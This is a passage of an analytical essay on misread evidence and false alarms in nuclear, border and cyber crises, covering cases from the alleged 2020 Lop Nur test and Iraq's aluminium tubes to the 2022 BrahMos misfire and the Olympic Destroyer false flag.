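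But the signal was weak, and NORSAR had only one high-quality station. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR concluded it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, because earthquakes can produce similar patterns. CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can identify a nuclear test. Two earthquakes could produce such a pair, as could an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. CTBTO's estimated locations are about 60 km apart, which would rule out a collapsing cavity if they were accurate, but the locations of such weak events are very uncertain. The seismologist Steven Gibbons, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), also noticed that the trace labelled as the explosion contains an earlier signal from a similar direction.

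Other negative findings are weaker evidence. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told Michigan Public (2026) that public seismic data for that day contained no sign of a test near the site, but he said this before Yeaw announced the exact time. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against a test.

The central difficulty is the American claim that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that found decoupling in hard rock would probably reduce the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. NORSAR's Ben Dando told Brumfiel that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT without decoupling. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), the independent analyst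 Christopher Wright said that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused it. With a reduction of 20 to 40 times, a signal that looked like 3 tons would mean a blast of 60 to 120 tons, and one that looked like 30 tons would mean 600 to 1,200 tons. Decoupling is a real technique, but assuming it was used makes the claim of a nuclear test hard to disprove, because a hidden test would produce a faint signal.

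More sensitive methods would detect more events that need explaining. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of data from the wider region, searching for signals that resembled known events. This search produced 30 small automatic detections, 12 of them on 22 June. CTBTO's reviewed list for those days has only one event in the area, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the 30 detections occurred at hours that suggest mining, though no analyst has checked them. *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026) reports nearly 1,400 earthquakes near North Korea's test site since the last test there in 2017. A system sensitive enough to detect muffled tests would need a good way to dismiss events like these.

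The 2020 case is therefore disputed, and nobody has shown that Washington misread the signal. Yeaw would not say whether the claim rested on secret intelligence. The geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that data from China's own earthquake network could settle the matter, but outsiders have little access to it. Each government also suspects the other's motives. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China said the accusation was a pretext for resuming US tests.

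### Empty tunnels and aluminium tubes

In August 1998, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. The site was 40 km from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, and officials feared it was for a secret reactor that would break a 1994 agreement to freeze the weapons programme. In *NORTH KOREA’S UNDERGROUND CONSTRUCTION*, Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, pointed out that the country builds underground for many purposes and argued for an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

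North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million to let Americans in, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security. It settled for food aid. Fourteen American officials and experts visited in May 1999 and found a large, empty and unfinished tunnel complex (*US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock. The team concluded that the layout was unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, according to FAS's summary of its report. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

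There was no reactor in the tunnels, but critics noted that North Korea could have converted them later, and no inspection could have shown what it had meant to do with them. The visit was probably worth the price because it stopped the suspicion from growing into a crisis, as happened with Iraq.

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy, and they had a shipment stopped in Jordan. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and had the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq already made. The CIA replied that rockets did not need such a strong alloy or such precise manufacturing. The Army's specialists on foreign weapons agreed, which seemed to confirm the CIA's view independently.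 A presidential commission later found that these specialists had overlooked an American rocket made of the same alloy.

A US intelligence estimate in October 2002 concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department rejected the claim that aluminium tubes sought by Iraq were for enriching uranium, but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that the tubes were probably for rockets and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forged. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. The estimate was proven wrong, though the Bush administration also had other reasons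 for going to war.

A modern program could have matched the tubes to the rocket in seconds, but this would have added little because the Energy Department had already matched them. The agencies erred in how they weighed the match against an expectation that Iraq was hiding something. Software can also introduce false claims, as in the 2026 report on a Chinese ship's cargo.

### Programmes that went unnoticed

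The expectation about Iraq came from an earlier mistake in the opposite direction. When the coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later identified more than 20. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with giant magnets, a method so old and inefficient that few analysts thought to look for it. IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, the main research centre, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in other buildings. The presidential commission found that this experience had made analysts in 2002 too ready to treat missing evidence as proof of successful concealment. The US Navy had similarly overcorrected between the attack on the Stark and the shootdown by the Vincennes.

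Iraq was not the only miss.

| Case | What American intelligence missed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, to 1991 | Most of a large bomb programme | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| India, 1998 | Final preparations for nuclear tests | India announced the tests |
| Syria, to 2007 | A reactor, until it was nearly finished | Photographs from inside the building |
| North Korea, 2010 | A completed centrifuge hall at Yongbyon | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

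In the Indian case, engineers knew roughly when American satellites passed overhead and did much of their work at night. Analysts also assumed that the new government would not carry out its promise to make India a nuclear power. The night work would also have hindered a classifier trained on pictures of earlier test preparations, because the satellite images did not show the revealing activity.

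These cases cannot show whether misses or false alarms are more common, because successfully hidden programmes and suspicions that analysts quietly dropped leave no case to count.

### Iran before and after the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA estimated that, when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The agency counts about 42 kg of such material as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. Inspectors could measure the declared uranium and visit the declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making. Iran had restricted that access in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022, which made it harder to rule out a secret plant.

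Officials disagreed much more about what Iran intended. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. She also called the uranium stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June Israel said it had intelligence of recent, concrete steps towards a weapon and that Iran could build one within months. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said days into the bombing that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, though its board had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

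These statements are less contradictory than they sound. A country can be weeks from having enough weapons-grade uranium without having decided to make a bomb, and Israel's claim of concrete steps could be true even if nobody had given an order to finish one. The evidence for that claim is mostly secret, and nobody independent has confirmed or disproved it, so it remains disputed, however much it may resemble the claims about Iraq in 2002. One important difference is that inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium, whereas analysts had inferred Iraq's supposed programme from purchases and behaviour.

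The bombing cut off much of the direct evidence. Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the attacks began. In November 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026. The figure of 440.9 kg of uranium still dates from the first day of the 2025 bombing. The agency cannot establish how much of it remains, in what form or where, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes,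 2026).

Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran cites security concerns. Both explanations could be true, since a government hiding uranium would keep inspectors out, and a government that feared their findings would guide the next attack might do the same.

Without inspections, analysts depend more on ambiguous signs and on what they already believe. Suppose satellite images show lorries at a tunnel entrance. They could be moving uranium, clearing rubble or bringing concrete to protect the site. If lorries are twice as likely to appear when Iran is moving uranium as when it isn't, an analyst who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to 18%, and one who began at 50% should raise it to 67%, so they would still disagree. If an inspector instead found a broken seal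 and an empty container, that evidence might be perhaps 100 times as likely if Iran had moved the uranium, and the analysts would reach 92% and 99% from the same starting points.

AI could find many more lorries, but this would help only if each sighting added new information. A program that treated ten days of lorries as ten independent pieces of evidence would double the odds ten times and raise the suspicion from 10% to more than 99%. But all ten sightings could have the same innocent explanation, such as a repair crew that came to work every day.

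## Mistaken sightings and stray missiles along disputed borders

Soldiers on a disputed border watch the same hills and sky every night, so they too can collect a long run of sightings that all have a single innocent explanation. They usually have less time to think than an analyst studying satellite images, and the other side's troops may be within rifle range.

### What watches the borders

India and China face each other along the Line of Actual Control (LAC), India and Pakistan along the Line of Control (LoC) in Kashmir, and the two Koreas across the demilitarised zone. Armies use automated surveillance in all three places, but much less is publicly known about it than about NORAD's computers in 1980.

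On the Indian side of the LoC, some of the equipment is clearly in service. A newspaper report reproduced by DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, describes a smart fence, drones and better patrol vehicles in the Rajouri and Poonch sectors. According to the report, soldiers had foiled every recent reported attempt to cross in Poonch, though that record leaves out anyone who crossed undetected. On the LAC, it is harder to tell which systems are working and which have only been announced. Indian officers have shown AI-equipped cameras at exhibitions since at least 2022, but it is unclear how many are in routine use.

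South Korea relies on cameras and fence sensors along its border that alert a soldier at a screen. In February 2021 a North Korean man swam around the eastern end of the border and walked inland for hours. South Korea's military found that cameras had filmed him ten times and that the system had raised two alarms, which the operator dismissed as false. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the border, and South Korean forces failed to shoot any of them down. The next day the air force scrambled jets against a radar contact that turned out to be a flock of birds.

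None of these armies appears to have published how often its border systems raise false alarms or miss threats. The public evidence consists of individual incidents, and most of the best-documented ones began with a person or an ordinary radar rather than an AI system.

### Two planets over Ladakh

Between August 2012 and February 2013, Indian soldiers near Pangong Tso, a high lake that the LAC crosses, recorded 329 sightings of unidentified flying objects. The objects were Jupiter and Venus, according to UAS Vision's *Indian Army Mistook Venus and Jupiter for Chinese Spy UAS*, a reprint of a report in the Kolkata newspaper *The Telegraph*. The soldiers believed the objects had crossed the line 155 times. It was reasonable to suspect Chinese drones, because both armies flew drones and reports of border violations were rising.

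One object appeared at about 6 p.m. and stayed until 5 a.m., and the other was visible from 4 a.m. to 11 a.m. A soldier who regularly kept watch had noticed that the time one object appeared shifted by four minutes a day. This suggested a star or distant planet, since these rise about four minutes earlier each day as the Earth moves around the Sun, but nobody recognised the clue until the army asked the Indian Institute of Astrophysics for help. The astronomers had soldiers measure the objects' direction and height above the horizon with a theodolite, a surveying instrument. Six days of readings matched Jupiter's path, and the description of the morning object fitted Venus.

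An observer without instruments can judge the direction of a light in the sky but not its distance, so all 155 reports of violations relied on guesses about distance. To such an observer, a planet rising in the east, over Chinese-held territory, would seem to approach the line and cross it.

The army called in scientists, and nobody fired. The correction was timely, because that April Indian and Chinese troops began a stand-off elsewhere in Ladakh, one of three between 2013 and 2015 that Carnegie India (2023) studied. If sentries had still been reporting nightly incursions, commanders would have had a false reason to see the stand-off as part of something larger. Border violations in this region had served as a pretext for war in 1962 (Vincent, 2013, *Indian army mistakes planets for 'Chinese spy drones'*).

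Software that compared each sighting with a table of planetary positions would have identified the objects as planets on the first night. A drone classifier without such a table might have made the same mistake as the sentries and given its wrong answer a confidence score.

### The objects shot down in February 2023

In late January 2023, a Chinese balloon about 200 feet tall drifted over Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The US government said it was a spy balloon, and the Chinese government said it was a research airship blown off course. The episode embarrassed NORAD, whose sensors had missed at least four similar balloons between 2016 and 2020. NORAD learned of those balloons from intelligence agencies, according to *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*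 (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025).

The radars had missed slow objects largely because their software was set to ignore them. In the Department of Defense briefing transcript *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained that radars use "velocity gates" to remove slow-moving clutter. Without them, operators would see far more birds and weather. Officials said NORAD did not routinely analyse up to 98% of its raw radar data. After the Chinese balloon incident, NORAD adjusted the gates, which in effect lowered its alarm threshold for slow, small objects. It has not published the size of the change, but even a small one could matter. Relaxing a filter so that it discards 96% of the data instead of 98% would double the amount analysts have to examine.

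Fighters then shot down three more objects in three days.

| Date | Place | Height | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Off northern Alaska | 40,000 feet | Unknown, since searchers found no debris |
| 11 February | Yukon, Canada | 40,000 feet | A hobby club's balloon, though searchers found no debris |
| 12 February | Lake Huron | 20,000 feet | A weather balloon, judging by debris found on the shore in March |

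The Yukon object was probably a 32-inch balloon that went missing on its seventh trip around the world. This identification is based on where an Illinois club lost contact with the balloon, off Alaska, and on forecasts that it would drift towards the Yukon. The balloon cost less than $100, and the missile that probably destroyed it cost about $400,000. According to Glesby and Lackenbauer, the club had registered the balloon with the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, but not with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aviation authorities therefore lacked a record that might have explained the object.

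Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, saw "some sort of pattern" in the four objects and thought their timing was no coincidence. He was probably right, but the most likely common cause was that NORAD had changed its radar settings and was on heightened alert. President Joe Biden later said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky.

VanHerck judged that the three objects posed no military threat. Officials said they shot them down because the objects flew where they might endanger airliners and because nobody could rule out that they were spying. They destroyed each object within about a day of detecting it, even though they could not identify it, but had let a balloon they knew to be Chinese fly on for days. They had waited partly because that balloon flew above airline traffic and its debris could have killed people on the ground. Politicians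 then criticized Biden for the delay, which probably made waiting again less attractive.

As NORAD intended, the new settings let its radars detect objects they would previously have ignored. But NORAD's ability to identify those objects had not improved as much. On the evening before the Lake Huron shootdown, F-15s searched over Montana for what was probably the same object but failed to find it before dark, and officials called the contact an anomaly. Harmless balloons are also very common. A Chinese diplomat who mocked the shootdowns cited a World Meteorological Organization figure of nearly 1,000 weather balloons a day worldwide.

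A trained AI classifier could probably learn to recognise that balloons drift with the wind. But if its developers had trained it on tracks that had passed through the old filter, the training data would have included hardly any balloons. Biden ordered a more basic remedy, an up-to-date database of unmanned objects in the air, which would help a person or a classifier about equally.

### Drone scares in Europe and Texas

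About 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Over the following weeks, people reported drones above airports and military bases across northern Europe, and Copenhagen's airport closed for several hours. Some politicians suspected Russia. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch later reviewed about 60 reported incidents and found no public proof of a drone in most of them. Some were aircraft or stars. Others may well have been real drones, since a lack of public proof doesn't rule that out. After the incursion into Poland it was sensible to take such reports more seriously, but the incursion also gave many more people a reason to watch the night sky and assume that what they saw was a hostile drone.

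Border officers appear to have fired a high-energy laser at a harmless object near Fort Bliss, a large army base beside El Paso, Texas. An unnamed US official told NPR, in a report carried by WRVO (2026), that the Pentagon had let the officers use the laser against what they thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. The object now seems to have been a metallic party balloon, and a source also described it as a balloon in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026).

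Late on 10 February 2026, days after the shot, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, then reopened it within hours. The Trump administration said cartel drones had crossed the border. According to the German broadcaster DW, unnamed officials told reporters that the FAA was worried the laser could endanger aircraft, a risk the agencies had planned to discuss on 20 February. Both explanations could be true, since cartels do fly drones there. No public account explains which sensor or person identified the balloon as a drone, or whether any AI was involved.

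### India's stray missile of March 2022

A stray missile is a real weapon, but it is unclear whether anyone meant to fire it. At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object over India. It turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and fell near the city of Mian Channu at 6:50. Pakistani officers quoted by Dawn (2022) said it flew 124 km over Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, at a height used by several airliners nearby. The object, a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile without a live warhead, damaged property but killed nobody.

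Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. If their account is right, this was a near miss between two nuclear-armed states, but no official has confirmed it. Pakistan's public response was calm, and its military spokesman called the missile "certainly unarmed" and left it to India to explain.

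An Indian account contradicts part of this story. Businessworld's *Commanding Officer, Others To Blame For Accidentally Firing BrahMos Missile Into Pakistan* says Pakistan's air defences apparently failed to detect the missile. Pakistan's detailed timings make detection more likely, although it published them a day later and could have reconstructed them from recordings. If nobody in Pakistan saw the missile coming, the case is less reassuring, because nobody had to decide in those minutes whether it was an attack.

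India first blamed its accidental launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 its air force blamed officers for departing from standard procedure and dismissed three of them, according to Kadidal (2022), in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*. The air force later told a court that crews preparing a road convoy had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. The government also told the court that the launch could have led to a warlike situation, but it was defending a dismissal and so had a reason to stress the mistake's seriousness.

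Some people still think the launch was intentional. A commentary published by the Atlantic Council argues that Indian air force personnel may have wanted to provoke Pakistan into mobilising, or to test whether the missile could evade Pakistani radar, and cites India's failure to use the military hotline as evidence. The connector explanation is more convincing because it is specific and embarrassing to the air force, and confusion or embarrassment could also explain the silence. But the evidence for the connector explanation comes from India's own inquiry. In *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called an internal inquiry insufficient and demanded a joint one, which never took place.

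### Hotlines and advance notice

The most important of the several hotlines between India and Pakistan connects their armies' directors general of military operations. They have long used it to clarify troop movements and ceasefire violations, and in February 2021 they promised to use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". A stray missile created such a situation a year later.

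Bloomberg News and the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) both report that the hotlines went unused, but Businessworld reported that India immediately told Pakistan over a military hotline. Pakistan's behaviour fits the first account better. Pakistan publicly asked why India had not informed it at once, as Dawn reported, and India did not officially confirm the launch for 48 hours. Bloomberg's sources said that air force officials were busy shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches, which was a sensible priority, but someone else could have called Pakistan.

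Even a prompt call would probably have come too late to affect what Pakistan did while the missile was in the air, but it could have prevented retaliation afterwards, which was the more realistic danger.

The other safeguard is a 2005 agreement that requires each country to give the other at least 72 hours' notice before testing a ballistic missile, and to keep tests away from the border and the LoC (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). The agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. After the accident, analysts called for extending it, but India had little reason to agree. It had already punished the officers, and a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. The Stimson Center adds that India describes its cruise missiles as non-nuclear, and that putting them under the same rules as ballistic missiles would have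 blurred that distinction.

An extended agreement would have been useful for planned tests, but it could not have provided 72 hours' notice of an accident. It might even have made the accident easier to mistake for an attack, because the missile would have arrived without the required notice. Notice also has to reach radar operators, which it apparently did not when Norway launched its research rocket in 1995.

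### The missile that fell in Poland

On 15 November 2022, during one of Russia's largest missile attacks on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing a US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the story the next day. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed Russia, and Poland raised the readiness of some military units.

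Poland's foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made. This was weak evidence of who had fired it, because Ukraine also used air-defence missiles of Soviet design. A small slip in a summary can change "Russian-made missile" to "Russian missile", which is an accusation that Russia fired it.

The missile's path was better evidence of who fired it than its manufacturer was. Biden said within hours that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Zelensky rejected that conclusion at the time, but Polish press reports about the official investigation later supported it.

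NATO governments had several advantages that Pakistan lacked eight months earlier. They had their own surveillance of the area, so they did not have to rely on either side's account. The missile had already landed and no others followed, so waiting a day carried little risk. Once they suspected Ukraine of firing it, they also knew that Ukraine was friendly and had no motive to attack Poland.

### The fighting of May 2025

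Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on the night of 6–7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Four days of air, drone and missile attacks followed. The Indian strikes were deliberate and did not result from a faulty sensor, but false and disputed reports spread throughout the conflict.

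India and Pakistan disagree about who fired the projectiles that came down around Amritsar, an Indian city near the border, early on 8 May. India accused Pakistan of attacking targets in 15 places. Pakistan denied this and said India had fired on its own city. Pakistani officials gave different accounts of a fourth projectile. According to Dawn, the foreign minister said it had entered Pakistani airspace and air defences had destroyed it, whereas The Express Tribune quoted the military spokesman as saying it had veered towards Pakistani airspace and posed no threat. There is no good independent evidence that India attacked Amritsar, and the public record does not establish what each side's radars detected.

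Several Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. A fake video made with AI appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some news outlets repeated it. There is no public sign that either military acted on these reports.

There is less evidence about AI in the military systems themselves. Indian officials credited Akashteer, a network that automatically combines radar data for air-defence units, with helping to stop Pakistani drones, and officers later said AI tools had helped to analyse intelligence. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* finds that India's air defences appear to have largely defeated several waves of drones, though the scale of those attacks is uncertain. Neither government has published how many false tracks its systems produced or how often crews fired at nothing. There was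 a real risk of a serious mistake. In a briefing posted by the Consulate General of India in Hong Kong, Indian officials complained that Pakistan had kept its airspace open to airliners during a drone and missile attack. Iran had also kept its airspace open when it shot down Flight 752.

This time the two militaries used their hotline. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that day. The call came after days of fighting and outside pressure on both governments, so it shows that the hotline can help end a conflict once leaders want that, but not that anyone could use it to ask about an incoming missile.

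The time for such a check can be very short. The 2022 missile crossed Pakistan at about 33 km a minute, fast enough to travel the 25 km from the border to Lahore in about 45 seconds. American officers needed almost six minutes to dismiss the simulated attack of November 1979.

During the 2025 fighting, India fired BrahMos missiles at Nur Khan, an air base beside Pakistan's army headquarters. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He may have been exaggerating, because the base is roughly 90 km from the Line of Control, nearly three minutes' flight at the speed of the 2022 missile. But Pakistan could have been late to detect a missile flying low. Faster software might save some of those seconds by identifying the missile as a BrahMos, but it couldn't tell from a radar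 track what kind of warhead the missile carried.

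## Cyber intrusions and outages taken for something else

A radar track usually shows which country a missile came from, but when a computer network fails or a strange program turns up on it, officials may not know who is responsible. They can be wrong about who did it, whether it is an attack or an ordinary fault, and whether an intruder is spying or preparing for war. Even a government that correctly identifies a Chinese intruder could mistake routine spying for the first stage of sabotage.

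### How software detects and attributes intrusions

Some detection software compares files and network traffic with lists of known malicious programs and addresses, so it misses anything new. Other software learns what is normal on a network, such as which accounts log in at night, and flags departures from it. This second type can catch a new kind of attack, but it also flags changes caused by new employees, software updates and broken servers. Because real intrusions are rare, most alerts can be false even when the software is very accurate.

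Neither method identifies the intruder. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, lists the clues that analysts compare with past attacks: the intruder's methods, the choice of victims, the servers involved, traces such as file names, and the malicious program (malware) itself. Comparing malware is the easiest part to automate. Similarity software searches for pieces of a new program in a library of older programs whose authors analysts think they know.

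Code that matches an earlier attack identifies an intruder less reliably than a fingerprint identifies a burglar, because programmers copy one another. Two groups may use the same free tool, or one may imitate code that a security company has published. If analysts blamed the wrong group for an old attack, those who later match new code to it will repeat the mistake. Server addresses can also mislead, since intruders often reach a target through machines they have rented or broken into elsewhere.

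Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages or reports from informants. But Cisco Talos points out that they may be the least willing to share it, because that could expose their sources. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe an accusation without seeing the best evidence for it.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military systems, in what investigators named Solar Sunrise. Iraq was then blocking UN weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. According to the National Security Archive, investigators traced part of the intruders' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.

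The targets were also consistent with an Iraqi attack. George Tenet, the CIA director, later testified that the intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military relied on to send forces abroad. Iraq might have attacked the same systems to slow the deployment.

After about three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older Israeli teenager who had guided them. One later account adds a Canadian. The hackers had exploited a single weakness in a common operating system, so the choice of bases, which looked systematic, may have depended on little more than which ones ran the vulnerable software.

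It is unclear how firmly officials believed that Iraq was behind the intrusions. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, said Washington "assumed" it was (quoted in Acton, 2020, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*). But John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, though an overseas link left some doubt (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). Hamre was speaking after the arrests, when it was easy to remember having doubted that Iraq was responsible. Suspicion of Iraq probably weakened early but lasted until investigators found the teenagers.

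The National Security Archive's account mentions no retaliation against Iraq. Officials could wait three weeks because the intruders had not disabled anything. If the logistics systems had failed while the Marines were deploying, officials would have been under much more pressure to respond. Faster analysis would have helped only partly, because investigators also needed court orders and cooperation from the universities and companies whose machines the intruders had passed through.

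### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware took down the Games' website and Wi-Fi and stopped ski lifts at a nearby resort. The program, which analysts called Olympic Destroyer, was built to wipe files, so it was clearly an attack. Within days, security companies had found clues that pointed to three different countries.

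| Clue | Where it pointed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool | China (a group called APT3) | The tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| A function that makes encryption keys | China (APT10) | Another group could have copied it |
| The way it spread through networks | Russia (the NotPetya malware) | It used ordinary Windows tools |
| The way it wiped files, and a file name | North Korea (the Lazarus group) | Analysts had already published both |
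| A hidden record of how the program was built | North Korea (Lazarus) | Somebody had forged it |

The hidden record seemed the most convincing evidence. Microsoft's programming tools add it automatically, and it lists the tools that produced a file. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported in Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* that its similarity system found a 100% match with Lazarus malware and no match with any other known file. That figure measured how alike the records were, but in a hurried summary it could easily have been confused with the probability that North Korea was responsible.

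Kaspersky's researchers doubted that Lazarus was responsible. North Korea had little reason to sabotage a ceremony that its leader's sister was attending, and the malware used the password "123", whereas Lazarus normally used passwords of more than 30 characters. The researchers then found that the record listed programming tools from the 1990s, but the program itself contained start-up code from a 2010 version of those tools. They concluded that the attackers had copied the record from Lazarus malware. A later version of the malware, apparently built in a hurry during the attack, had a genuine record, probably because the attackers forgot to fake it.

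Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February and published its evidence of forgery in March. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) raised the possibility of a false flag (clues planted to incriminate someone else). About two weeks after the attack, *The Washington Post* cited unnamed US officials who blamed Russian military intelligence. Securelist dismissed such reports as rumours because they contained nothing outsiders could verify.

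The officials were almost certainly right. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyberattacks that included this one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The charges have not been proven in court. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the UK government said it was at least 95% confident that Russia was responsible, and said the attackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

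The wiping method, the file name and the build record could have looked like three independent reasons to blame North Korea, even though one attacker could have planted all three. Political context helped Kaspersky's researchers doubt the match, but in 1998 it had made the Iraqi explanation more believable, so an analyst can't simply give it more weight, or less, in every case.

### Spying, sabotage and shared nuclear systems

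Spies and saboteurs may use the same methods to get into a network. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) finds that intrusions that lay the groundwork for a later attack are difficult to distinguish from espionage. It concludes that the risk of unintended escalation from cyber capabilities in a US-China crisis "cannot be dismissed". Acton notes that even if defenders prove that an intruder's program can only copy files, the intruder could bring in a destructive program through the same weakness until the defenders fix it.

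The danger is greatest on networks connected to nuclear weapons. Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that countries increase the risk of nuclear war when they use the same warning and communication systems for conventional and nuclear forces. For example, American early-warning systems detect nuclear missiles but also supply data to missile defences, so China or Russia would have strong reasons to disable them in a conventional war. If they did, the United States would find it harder to detect a nuclear attack and might conclude that one was imminent.

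This could happen even if the United States did not fear losing all its nuclear weapons. American policy in 2018 explicitly left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear warning and command systems. China and Russia have more reason to worry that a first strike could disarm them, so they might respond to a similar intrusion by dispersing their nuclear forces or threatening to use them.

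Acton's 2020 article adds several ways for this to happen without a deliberate attack on a nuclear system. Defenders could mistake spying for sabotage, or malware meant for a conventional network could accidentally spread to a nuclear one. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks, so during a crisis with one of them, officials might also blame that country for another's intrusion.

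A false alarm could arise without an intruder. If an old component failed, operators who feared hackers might blame a cyberattack, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible for the fault. Leaders who thought an enemy's cyberattacks were undetectable could also suspect one when nothing seemed wrong. This part of Acton's argument is more plausible because NORAD was ready during the Cold War to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a possible sign of attack.

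Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, argue that a country in this position has many better options than using its nuclear weapons before it loses them. They also note that countries have attacked systems with both conventional and nuclear roles without causing a nuclear war. Later events support their argument. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

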